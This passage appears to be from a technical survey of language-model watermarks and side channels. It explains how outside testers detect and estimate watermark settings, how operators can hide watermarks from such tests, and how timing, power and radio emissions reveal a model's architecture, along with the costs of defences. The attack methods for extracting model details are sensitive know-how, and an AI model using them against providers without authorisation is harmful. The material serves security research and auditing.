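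Many watermarks, including Gumbel sampling, meet only a weaker standard called distortion-free, which requires the model's probabilities to stay the same on average over all possible keys. But an operator normally uses one key for a long time, and under that key the same recent tokens always push the next choice in the same direction. A tester who can make the model repeat those tokens can detect the bias.

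Christ and colleagues avoid this by giving nearly every answer its own seed. The system starts each answer with ordinary random sampling and tracks how much randomness it has used. After λ bits, it combines the tokens so far with the key and uses the result to choose the rest of the answer. Two answers almost never start with the same λ bits of randomness, so the system almost never reuses keyed numbers. Answers too short or predictable to reach λ bits contain no watermark.

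### What this implies for the architecture

This definition rules out any efficient program that estimates the architecture noticeably better from watermarked text than from ordinary text. Suppose a program estimates a model's width to within 10% in 60% of attempts on ordinary text and in 75% on watermarked text. A tester who knows the true width could run the program on answers from the second box and guess "watermarked" whenever the estimate is within 10%. The two probabilities in the definition would then differ by 15 percentage points, which is far from negligible.

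The tester is allowed to know the width, because the definition covers every efficient program, including one with the correct width written into it.

An undetectable watermark also can't hide the architecture from someone who studies the text, just as it can't expose it. If the watermark made a tester's estimates noticeably worse, the tester could use those errors to detect it.

The guarantee covers only the text, not log-probabilities or timing. Log-probabilities could reveal the watermark if the API calculated them after applying it. Timing could also reveal it, as the simplest scheme by Christ and colleagues illustrates. This scheme generates a complete answer and, if the answer contains enough randomness, applies a keyed function to it. If the function doesn't return b zeros, the scheme discards the answer and generates another. With b = 10, the detector would wrongly flag one in 1,024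 ordinary texts, and the model would have to write about 1,000 answers for each one it returned.

No efficient test of the text could detect this watermark, but anyone could detect it by timing the responses. A prompt with only one possible answer would need a single attempt, while a request for a story would take about 1,000 times as long as usual. The delay would mainly reveal the setting b, not the model's architecture. Christ and colleagues' main scheme chooses one token at a time and needs no retries, although Gloaguen and colleagues cite evidence that it is still slow.

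### Testing for a green list

Gloaguen and colleagues designed tests for three families of practical watermarks. The tester can send prompts and read the answers but can't change the temperature, see log-probabilities or query an unwatermarked copy of the model.

The test for green lists relies on the list depending only on the last few tokens. The prompt asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The tester varies the verb and the repeated digit. If there are enough digits to fill all the tokens that determine the list, changing the digit changes the green list but changing the verb doesn't.

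For example, suppose that an unwatermarked model chooses each of the four fruits 25% of the time. If only one fruit is green, a bias of δ = 2 raises its share to 71% and lowers each of the others to about 10%. These shifts should occur after the same digits whichever verb comes first. An unwatermarked model may choose mangoes more often after one verb and peaches more often after another, but the digit shouldn't affect its choices much.

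The full test has these steps:

1. The tester looks for a list of fruits from which the model doesn't always choose the same one, and notes its most common choice.
2. For each combination of ten verbs and nine digits, the tester collects 100 answers, which makes 9,000 in total. They calculate how often the model chose that fruit and convert each share p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. The tester compares each logit with the median for the same verb, and flags it if the difference is more than 1.96 times the typical spread.
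4. For each digit, the tester counts the verbs with an unusually high logit and those with an unusually low one, and keeps the larger count. The test statistic S is the highest of these counts minus the lowest.

If one digit makes the fruit the only green one and this is flagged for all ten verbs, that digit has a count of 10. Another digit may make all four fruits green, which changes nothing and gives a count of 0, so S is 10.

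The null hypothesis is that no watermark affects the choice after any digit. To find out how large S could be by chance, the tester shuffles the 90 logits 10,000 times and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as in the real data. To be cautious, Gloaguen and colleagues use the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for this share.

The tester can also estimate δ from the same data. To find how many previous tokens the watermark uses, the tester puts an extra digit in front of the repeated ones and varies the number of repetitions. The extra digit stops affecting the choice once there are enough repetitions to push it out of range. This takes another 5,000 requests, or 50,000 for a more complicated type of green list. Gloaguen and colleagues did not find a way to estimate γ, the fraction of the vocabulary that is green.

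### A worked example: counting repeated answers

Another family of watermarks uses a fixed secret sequence of numbers to choose tokens. Each answer starts at a random position in the sequence, and the same prompt with the same starting position always gives the same answer. A sequence with 256 positions therefore allows at most 256 different answers to a prompt.

The tester sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times, keeps 50 tokens of each answer, and counts how many different answers there are. If the sequence has K positions, the expected number of different answers after n requests is

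R(n) = K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

The term (1 − 1/K)ⁿ is the probability that a given position never comes up. With K = 2,048 and n = 1,000, it is 0.614, so the tester should see 2,048 × 0.386 = 791 different answers.

| Requests | Different answers without a watermark | With K = 2,048 | With K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 83 |
| 500 | 500 | 444 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 791 | 251 |

The null hypothesis is that every answer is different. Gloaguen and colleagues compare the observed curve with this prediction using the Mann-Whitney test, a standard test of whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another. On Mistral-7B, the p-value was about two in a million for 2,048 positions and far smaller for 256. These p-values are hard to take literally, because the test assumes independent observations and each point on the curve includes all the earlier ones. But the conclusion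 doesn't depend on them, because over 200 repeats among 1,000 long stories would be very hard to explain by chance.

An unwatermarked model could still fail this test if its answers varied little. To avoid such false positives, the tester has to choose an open-ended prompt and keep enough tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the number of chance repeats falls exponentially with answer length. They used 75 tokens instead of 50 for Claude 3, whose answers were less varied.

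Fitting the formula to the observed counts gives an estimate of K. Across five models, the estimates ranged from 256 to 259 when the true value was 256, and from 1,831 to 2,107 when it was 2,048. The lowest estimate was off by 217 but had a stated uncertainty of ±10, so the real errors can be much larger than the reported ones.

An operator can easily defeat this test by making the system ignore the watermark for a random 5% of tokens. Only about 8% of 50-token answers then follow the secret sequence throughout, so exact repeats become rare. With this change, the test no longer detected a sequence with 2,048 positions.

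### Testing for a cache, and the results

Some watermarking schemes cache the token sequences they have already used. When a sequence comes up again, they skip the watermark and sample normally. This hides the bias that repeated sampling would reveal, but it also lets a tester compare watermarked output with normal output.

The tester asks the model to choose between two fruits and to write a random string before its choice. The first answer puts the string in the cache, so the next 75 answers show the model's preference without the watermark. The tester then collects another 75 answers, making sure the cache is empty each time, for example by waiting or switching accounts. The null hypothesis is that the probability of choosing each fruit is the same in both sets, and Fisher's exact test gives the p-value. With one of these watermarks, δ-reweight, the key determines the choice, so one fruit's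 share might go from half of the answers to all or none of them.

| Family | Null hypothesis | Requests | Estimated cost | Settings that the tests estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | The digit doesn't affect the choice of fruit | 9,000 | under $3 | Bias δ, number of previous tokens used |
| Fixed sequence | All the long answers are different | 1,000 | about $0.30 | Length of the sequence |
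| Cache | Clearing the cache doesn't affect the choice of fruit | 150 | about $0.10 | Type of watermark, and sometimes its strength |

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models and reported that the median p-value was below 0.05 only when a watermark from the right family was present. Their full results support this, but the tests also missed two green-list watermarks on Qwen2-7B, with median p-values of 0.12 and 0.18. The cache test was the least dependable, finding one of the weaker watermarks in only 56% of runs on Llama-2-13B. On models with no watermark, at most 10% of runs of any test gave a p-value below 0.05, and usually far fewer did. Running all three tests on one model still carries a higher chance of a false positive than running one.

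The green-list test also detected Google's SynthID-Text on an open model, Gemma-7B, although SynthID-Text uses tournament sampling instead of green lists. The test still works because, with a fixed key, the tournament favours certain words after certain tokens. But the number of repeated digits had to exactly match the number of tokens that the watermark uses.

The tests found no significant evidence of these three kinds of watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The nine p-values ranged from 0.135 to 0.998. These results don't rule out a watermark, and they couldn't be checked because no provider had said that its model had one.

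### Water-Probe: one test for several families

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents Water-Probe, a single method for all the families it studies. Water-Probe checks whether changing the key has the same effect on the answers to two similar questions.

The watermark combines the preceding tokens with a master key that the tester can't change, so the tester changes the tokens to change the effective key. The prompt tells the model to write a meaningless string, such as "abcd", before it names a country with a large population. If the model is watermarked and switching to another string makes India more likely and China less likely, the same switch should have a similar effect when the tester rephrases the question. Without a watermark, any small changes should be unrelated from one phrasing to the next.

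Water-Probe ranks the possible answers by how often the model gives them, calculates how the ranks change between two strings, and measures how similar these changes are across questions. Across nine open models, the average similarity was 0.03 without a watermark, 0.42 with a standard green list and 0.85 with Gumbel sampling. Gumbel sampling is distortion-free, but with a fixed key it changes the probabilities much more than a green list does.

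A meaningless string has no effect on a watermark that starts at a random position in a fixed sequence. To test this kind of watermark, the tester asks the model to begin its answers with a few random words, such as a letter, a number and an animal. Answers that begin with the same words probably started at the same position, so the tester can group them. This method raised the average similarity from 0.03 to 0.42 for one watermark and 0.73 for another. It needs at least 10,000 samples, while 1,000 were enough for the simpler version.

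To control false positives, Liu and colleagues calculate

z = (similarity − 0.1) / σ

and treat a score above 4 as moderate evidence of a watermark. The 0.1 allows for the possibility that the strings affect the answers by themselves. It doesn't leave much room, since one unwatermarked model already scored 0.09. They also estimated σ, the standard deviation, from only three repetitions. If a model's true similarity were 0.1, a score above 4 could occur by chance in roughly 1% to 3% of tests, instead of about three in 100,000 if σ were known exactly. Most of the scores they report for watermarked models are so far above 0.1 that this makes little difference, but it could matter for a weak watermark.

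Liu and colleagues also propose a way to hide a watermark from their test. The system pairs each key with an inverse that has exactly the opposite effect on the probabilities, and picks one of the two at random for each answer. This reduced the similarity for a green list from 0.42 to 0.05 in the simpler version of the test. The method should also defeat the green-list test of Gloaguen and colleagues, because the opposite biases cancel out in the average. That test still worked when the system chose at random among three ordinary keys, which don't cancel out completely.

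### Quality tests on live users

Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text by comparing user feedback on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, some with the watermark and some without. They found no significant difference, which is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers noticeably worse.

It is much weaker evidence that nobody can detect the watermark. Ordinary users don't ask a model to name a fruit after the same digits thousands of times, and any bias towards particular words averages out over millions of unrelated conversations. The Gemma-7B result shows that a tester with the right prompts can detect SynthID-Text even though users don't notice it.

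Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) similarly states that its watermark has no practical impact on quality and that readers won't be able to distinguish watermarked text. The claim about readers doesn't cover testers who can send thousands of prompts.

### An audit of a deployed watermark

Anthropic's announcement let outside testers try these methods on a commercial model whose operator says it is watermarked. In September 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied them to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says carries a version of SynthID-Text. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as controls because Anthropic did not yet list them as watermarked.

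The green-list test detected no watermark on Fable in ten set-ups, although it could detect SynthID-Text on a small local model with similar numbers of answers. Desyatirikov found one possible explanation in how SynthID-Text handles repetition. Like the cached watermarks, it can skip the watermark when the same few tokens come up again. In the public code, only tokens in the answer count as repetition. If an operator also counts tokens in the prompt, the digits in the test prompt have already appeared, so the system leaves out the watermark where the tester looks for it.

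Desyatirikov confirmed this on the local model. The test statistic S was 9 with the standard watermark, but 1 when the system also counted the prompt, the same as with no watermark. More answers wouldn't have helped, because there was no signal at that point. This shows how the test can miss a watermark that is active everywhere else, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's system works this way.

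Two attempts to fix the test caused false positives. In one, the prompt described the digits in words, such as "twelve copies of the digit 3". Naming the digit changed which fruit the local model preferred, even without a watermark. In the other, the model had to write two lines with digits that either matched or differed. This worked on the local model but gave a positive result for both Fable and the unwatermarked Haiku. The instruction to repeat or change the digits had already affected the first fruit. Fable chose bananas 42% of the time with one instruction and 13% with the other. Neither model ever repeated its first fruit on the second line, so the difference carried over to the second fruit.

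The final version shows the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asks it to write the number without spaces and then choose a fruit. The nine numbers differ only in their last digit. Desyatirikov decided what would count as a positive result before collecting the data.

| Model | Watermarked in September, according to Anthropic | Requests refused | S | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
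| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes | 44% | 4 | 0.0005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no | 0% | 1 | 1.00 |

These results are inconclusive by the audit's own rules, although they look like a clear detection. Fable refused many more requests for some final digits than for others, which could have distorted its choices. The p-value also rises to 0.055 with a slightly different formula for the typical spread. When Desyatirikov ran the same prompts on an unwatermarked open model, Qwen3-8B, the last digit shifted its choices as much as it had shifted Fable's.

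By November 8, Anthropic listed both controls as watermarked, and Desyatirikov's retest of them produced the best evidence. One now showed a shift as large as Fable's, with the same pattern across the digits and no refusals. A natural preference for some digits wouldn't normally appear in an existing model at the same time as a watermark. Comparing a model with its own earlier results therefore leaves much less doubt than comparing it with other models.

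### What a test for architecture leakage would need

Testing whether a watermark reveals the architecture would require the same kind of comparison. Researchers would take models of known depth and width and try to estimate both with the watermark on and off. Desyatirikov notes that an outside auditor normally has no unwatermarked copy, but researchers can easily switch a watermark on and off in an open model.

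The models should come from one family, share a vocabulary and vary widely in size, unlike the four that Dang and colleagues used. The test should also leave a few models out of the training data, because otherwise it would measure identification rather than reconstruction.

The test needs several keys because a single key might happen to favour words that make a particular model easy to recognise. Researchers should choose the keys without regard to the model's size. They could then repeat the test with a separate key for each model, to see how much an operator would reveal by making that mistake.

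Tests with the watermark on and off should use the same number of requests and tokens, including any requests that the model refuses. More data usually gives better estimates, so the effect of unequal amounts could be mistaken for leakage. Even with equal amounts, estimates may be worse with the watermark on, for example if NightVision had to work with the repeated answers that Gumbel sampling can give.

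| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Watermark off, and off again | How much the estimates vary by chance |
| Watermark off and on, with several keys | Whether the watermark changes the error in depth, width or parameter count |
| One key for all models, and a separate key for each | Whether the key reveals which model answered |
| Watermark software removed, and running at zero strength | How much delay comes from the software alone |

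Researchers should report the change in estimation error for each model. If they test 32 models and the change has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across models, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about five points. Testing each model with five keys would make the result for that model more precise, but wouldn't be equivalent to testing 160 models.

This experiment could be much cheaper than using NightVision on a commercial API. Researchers can calculate the probabilities for a prompt once on their own machines, then draw as many watermarked and ordinary samples from those probabilities as they like.

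Testing for latency leaks requires running the model. Researchers would measure the time to first token at several prompt lengths, and the gaps between output tokens, with the watermark on and off. A delay that grows with the number of layers would leak information about the architecture, while a delay that is the same for every model would reveal at most that there is a watermark. Watermarks that change a model's internal routing, like PathMark, would need separate tests on one chip and on several.

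Even an undetectable watermark would be worth testing, because the software may contain mistakes and the guarantee doesn't cover latency.

### What current benchmarks measure

Li and colleagues' *MarkSec* benchmark evaluates attempts to learn a watermark's rules, remove it or forge it, taking text quality into account. It isn't designed to measure what a watermark reveals about a model's architecture or size. The attacker in the study doesn't know the model's parameters and doesn't try to learn about them. Still, the benchmark's shared models, watermarks and reporting rules could be a useful starting point for an architecture test that uses models of different sizes and a new measure of success.

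Watermark designers sometimes consider speed and how much information about the model a detector needs. *ByteMark* (2026) aims for a watermark that several providers can share, with a detector that needs only the text, a common key and a public specification. Such a detector wouldn't have to reveal a model's vocabulary, and a common key wouldn't distinguish one model from another. *ByteMark* also aims to keep the added latency low, but to limit overhead rather than leakage. A small delay could still leak information if it varied with the architecture.

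Anthropic says it is adding watermarks to models released before August 2, 2026, which allows a limited test on a commercial service. Anyone who recorded Haiku 4.5's response times before the change could compare them with new measurements. A difference might come from new hardware or other traffic instead of the watermark, so the comparison would be more convincing if it included several models that received the watermark on different dates.

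## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most published defences against side channels protect users' prompts or a model's weights. Some also hide the architecture, but others leave it as easy to measure as before. Few papers report a defence's overhead on a large language model, so much of the evidence comes from single GPUs and microcontrollers.

### Random delays, rounding and padding

Removing logit bias from APIs made a model's width much harder to find but did nothing about timing. Ellis and colleagues conclude that operators would have to defend against timing attacks as well. The simplest defence is to hold back each response for a random time. However, an observer can repeat the same request and average the results. If the delays have a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average of n responses is about

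σ / √n

With σ = 100 milliseconds, the error falls to 10 milliseconds after 100 requests and to 1 millisecond after 10,000.

NightVision estimates depth from the slope of response time against the square of the prompt length. Averaging doesn't remove the mean of the delays, but if the delays are unrelated to prompt length, their mean changes only the intercept of that line and hardly affects the depth estimate.

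Suppose a model takes one second to process 10,000 tokens and four seconds to process 20,000. The observer needs the difference between the two times:

| Defence | Average time, 10,000 tokens | Average time, 20,000 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Random delay averaging 0.1 s | 1.1 s | 4.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Rounding up to a multiple of 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
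| Padding to 5 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s | none |

Rounding gives a wrong answer at these two lengths, but an observer can get around it by trying other lengths. As the prompt gets longer, the response time jumps from 2.5 to 5 seconds at about 15,800 tokens, and from 5 to 7.5 seconds at about 22,400. The true times at those jumps must be almost exactly 2.5 and 5 seconds, which is enough to calculate the slope.

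Padding every response to a fixed time works better because it leaves no slope to measure. But if that time is five seconds, a customer with a one-line question waits five seconds for the first word. The operator could shorten the wait with a schedule, such as 1.5 seconds for prompts of up to 10,000 tokens and 5 seconds for longer prompts of up to 20,000. The times would then depend on the schedule and not on the model, unless the server missed a deadline on a busy day, when the late responses would show how fast the model is.

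Slowing every response by the same secret factor would make a model look deeper than it is. This defence fails if the operator also serves an open model with the same slowdown, because an observer can use that model to work out the factor.

The most detailed measurements of timing defences come from Sun and Xiao's *Where the Savings Go* (2026), which studied a different problem. It tested whether an attacker could tell that another customer had recently sent a particular text to a server with a shared prompt cache. If the text is in the cache, the server has less to do, and every request queued behind it finishes earlier. With 1,024 tokens cached on an Nvidia L40S GPU, each of 16 waiting requests finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker sends short requests before and after the text and measures when those requests finish.

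Sun and Xiao measure the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't. An advantage of 1 means the attacker is always right, and 0 means they are guessing. Random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which an earlier paper had proposed, left an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. An attacker who averages over 16 requests can reduce the error to 5 milliseconds, far less than the 69-millisecond shift caused by caching. To cut the advantage to 0.1, the random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response.

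Sun and Xiao also tested padding that made the GPU release its results at fixed deadlines. With no safety margin, the advantage was 0.98, because the GPU ran slightly faster after a rest and missed fewer deadlines. A 5% margin removed the signal and made each step only 2.3% longer. But in a second run, margins of 3%, 5% and 7% left an advantage of between 0.19 and 0.57, which the researchers traced to differences of about ten microseconds in the release times.

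These margins only had to cover small variations in one model's speed. Hiding the architecture would need much more padding, because a small model would have to respond as slowly as a large one.

Padding every output token would also remove the gaps that Alhazbi and colleagues used to recognise commercial models. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study of how encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a conversation, instead favours sending dummy packets at random moments. This uses extra bandwidth but doesn't slow down the answer. The dummy packets only reduced the attack's score from 98.1% to 93.3% for GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier.

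### Isolating prompt caches

Giving each customer a separate cache stops customers from detecting each other's prompts. How much this slows responses depends on how often different customers send the same text. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that the share of text a server could reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% across three datasets. In their tests, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

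SafeKV keeps new text private until a series of filters has checked it for personal information, then shares whatever seems harmless. Compared with full isolation, it reduced the added delay by up to 41% and raised the server's throughput by up to 2.66 times. If the filters miss something private, other customers can detect it until a second safeguard flags the suspicious traffic.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) shares the whole cache but monitors requests for signs of an attack. An attacker guessing a secret text has to try many different continuations of the same beginning. Once a sensitive beginning has had too many continuations, Mirage delays the responses so that cached prompts appear to take as long as uncached ones, while the GPU moves on to other work. With this defence, three known attacks did little better than guessing. Full isolation, by comparison, increased ordinary users'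 median time to first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters.

Delaying the response may not be enough. Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defence that made the response to a cached prompt look exactly like the response to an uncached one. Requests queued behind the cached prompt still finished early, which left the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Mirage probably has the same problem, because it also lets the GPU start on the next request straight away.

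None of these systems hides the architecture. An observer using NightVision times their own prompts, so it doesn't matter whether other customers share the cache. Mirage could help the observer slightly, since NightVision relies on the time an uncached prompt takes.

Sun and Xiao prove that if customers can notice any benefit from text that others have cached, they can also use that benefit as a signal. Similarly, if a smaller model answers faster and the operator passes that speed on, customers can measure it and use it as a clue to the model's size.

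### Restricted readings and dedicated machines

An operator can hide a GPU's power and temperature readings from ordinary users, as Nvidia recommends for security-sensitive uses. This should stop Energon, the attack that identified language models from those readings, while using almost no computing time, but customers would lose a convenient way to monitor their own programs. Reporting the readings less often would be a weaker defence, because even an average over a minute would show how heavily a model uses the GPU.

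Restricting access to one measurement doesn't stop attacks that use another. Energon gets around the limits on Nvidia's profiling counters by using the power meter, and PAGE404, which times data transfers, works without either. Xiao and colleagues say that operators can effectively mitigate attacks launched from the same machine, but the defences they cite mainly concern processor caches.

A dedicated machine blocks all these attacks because no other customer can run a program on it, but the customer has to pay for any unused capacity. A customer whose model needs a quarter of a GPU would pay for a whole one, which is four times as much. For a model that already fills several GPUs, the extra cost is close to zero. A dedicated machine does not protect against the staff who run it.

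### Shielding, jamming and dummy work

Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to prevent attacks from a distance, although they did not test it. If a metal case reduced the signal to a tenth, the range of the radio attack ModelSpy would fall in proportion, from about six metres to about 60 centimetres. Real cases need openings for cables and cooling air, and these openings let some radiation escape. Shielding also can't stop an attacker who opens the case or measures the current in a power cable outside it.

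Jamming means transmitting noise on the same frequencies as the GPU's signals. The GPUs that Xiao and colleagues tested give off detectable signals throughout the 5 to 6 GHz range, so a jammer would also disrupt nearby Wi-Fi. The jammer would also have to be fairly strong, since ModelSpy still labelled most time steps correctly with a busy Wi-Fi access point a metre from the computer.

An operator could also run dummy networks alongside the real one. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this worked, but warn that it can greatly increase the time per answer. If the dummy networks take up half of the GPU's capacity, the operator needs twice as many GPUs. The dummy work also has to vary, because an observer could learn a fixed pattern and subtract it.

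Adding dummy layers to the model would make both power measurements and response times misleading. If a model with 64 layers ran 16 extra ones of the same size and discarded their results, an observer would count 80. Each token would take 25% more computation, and making the model look twice as deep would double the computation. Delaying responses would waste less GPU capacity, because the GPU can serve other customers in the meantime.

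A defence that only makes the observer less accurate may not prevent much harm. Xiao and colleagues built surrogate models from ModelSpy's imperfect reconstructions and used them to prepare misleading images. These images fooled the original networks about 20% more often than images prepared on a collection of standard models. Their success rates were within 4% of those for images prepared on surrogates with exactly the right architecture.

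### Constant-time code, masking and shuffling

Cryptographers developed these techniques to protect secret keys. In neural networks, they mainly protect weights and inputs.

Constant-time code takes the same amount of time whatever numbers it processes. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) showed that weights and inputs can be recovered from the timing of individual operations on microcontrollers. One of these operations was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Ordinary code checks the sign and then follows one of two branches, which can take different amounts of time. The constant-time version turns the sign into a mask of all ones or all zeros and combines it with the number. It runs the same steps for 123 and −123, although the results are 123 and 0.

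Maji and colleagues also replaced floating-point numbers with a fixed-point format, so that multiplication takes constant time. On the ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit chip, 25 multiplications and additions took 8,541 processor cycles instead of 6,828, an increase of 25%. On an ARM Cortex-M0+, the same work took 2,258 cycles instead of 8,406, because that chip can multiply whole numbers in hardware but has to do floating-point arithmetic in software. The new format reduced the storage for weights by a quarter.

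Constant-time code doesn't hide the architecture, because a network with more layers still performs more operations. It didn't fully protect the weights either, since Maji and colleagues recovered a weight's sign and size from the power draw of their own constant-time multiplication. The constant-time ReLU also drew noticeably different power for positive and negative numbers, and little more than 25 measurements were enough to show the difference.

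**Masking** splits each secret number into random parts. A weight of 5 might be 12 − 7 in one run and 8 − 3 in the next. The chip works on each part separately, so an attacker learns little about the 5 from the power draw at any moment. Multiplying a masked weight by an ordinary input takes two multiplications instead of one. Activation functions are harder to mask because the result depends on the whole number.

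**Shuffling** performs the multiplications within a layer in a new random order on each run. If a neuron has 784 inputs, a given weight is used at a given moment in only one of every 784 runs on average, so an attacker needs many more traces to find a pattern.

Horvath and colleagues suggest masking or shuffling to defend against close-range attacks on GPUs, but don't measure the overhead. Neither technique changes how many layers the network has. Masking makes the layers take longer, which could mislead an observer about their width, but an observer who knew about the masking could correct for it.

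### How laboratories test hardware for leaks

The standard test is Test Vector Leakage Assessment, or TVLA. The tester records many traces while the device processes the same input every time, and many more while the input changes at random. If the signal doesn't depend on the data, the two groups should look alike. At each moment in the traces, the tester calculates Welch's t-statistic:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(S₁²/n + S₂²/n)

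Here S₁² and S₂² are the variances of the two groups and n is the number of traces in each. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. If there is no leak, a value this extreme occurs about seven times in a million.

The result depends heavily on the number of traces. If the groups' means differ by 0.1 and both standard deviations are 1, the device passes with 1,000 traces per group (t is about 2.2) but fails with 10,000 (t is about 7.1).

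TVLA can also miss a leak that doesn't change the mean. If the signal is always about 5 for the fixed input, and is 4 half the time and 6 half the time for random inputs, both means are 5. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose the Anderson-Darling test instead, which compares the whole distributions. The tester sorts the measurements from both groups into a single list and calculates

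A² = Σ (2Mᵢ − i)² / (i(2n − i))

for i from 1 to 2n − 1, where Mᵢ is how many of the i smallest measurements come from the first group. If the groups are well mixed, Mᵢ is always close to i/2 and the sum is small. Mikulec and colleagues count a value above 11.18 as a leak, which gives the same rate of false alarms as TVLA's 4.5.

They tried both tests on a microcontroller running one neuron of a digit-recognition network, with its 784 multiplications shuffled. In one representative experiment with 25,000 traces per group, t stayed below 4.5, while A² exceeded its threshold at three moments. Those three crossings are less convincing than the strict threshold suggests, because testing 108,300 moments should produce about 0.7 false alarms. But in all four experiments, once they had about 20,000 traces per group, A² stayed above the threshold as they added more.

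Mikulec and colleagues used the two strongest of these moments to attack one weight. With enough of their 50,000 traces, they found its exponent, which put the weight's size between 1/16 and 1/8. There were only 14 possible exponents, because they had assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5 and tried values in steps of 0.0001. The same attack did worse at the moments TVLA identified. The result shows that shuffling left some information in the traces, but finding one exponent is still far from recovering a network.

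A device that passes either test showed no significant difference for the inputs, number of traces and probe position used in the test. More traces or a better probe could still reveal a leak. If a device fails, its signal depends on its data, but an attacker may not be able to exploit that in practice, as Horvath and colleagues found with a language model's weights at a distance.

Passing TVLA is also almost no evidence that the architecture is hidden. The test compares two groups of traces from the same network, so any pattern that reveals the layers appears in both and cancels out. A device could pass even if anyone could count 16 layers by eye in its traces. To test for architecture leakage, a laboratory would have to compare networks of different depths or widths.

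### Secrecy, auditors and customers

Defences that hide a model's size from competitors also hide it from customers. If a provider pads all response times to a fixed schedule, customers can't tell from the speed whether it has replaced a large model with a cheaper one. Removing logit bias had a similar side effect, because full lists of logits had also let customers notice when a provider changed its model.

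Defences that protect the privacy of users' prompts mostly don't make the model harder to audit. With separate caches, auditors can still time their own requests, and dedicated machines don't affect measurements made through the API. Padding, dummy layers and restrictions on log-probabilities are harder to justify because they make the service slower, more expensive or less informative for every customer.

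Defences might not hinder auditors much at present, because outside measurements are still poor evidence of a model's size. NightVision's estimates are too inaccurate to support an accusation that a provider is serving a smaller model than it claims. Comparing a service's response times with its earlier ones could be more useful, but new chips or different software might also cause a sudden change.

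A provider could instead let an auditor inspect the model in confidence. OpenAI did something similar when it confirmed the widths that Carlini and colleagues had found. An audit gives an exact answer and can keep it from competitors, but the auditor depends on the provider's cooperation and needs some way to confirm that the inspected model is the one customers get. Measurements through the API are much less precise, but they test the service customers use and don't require the provider's consent.
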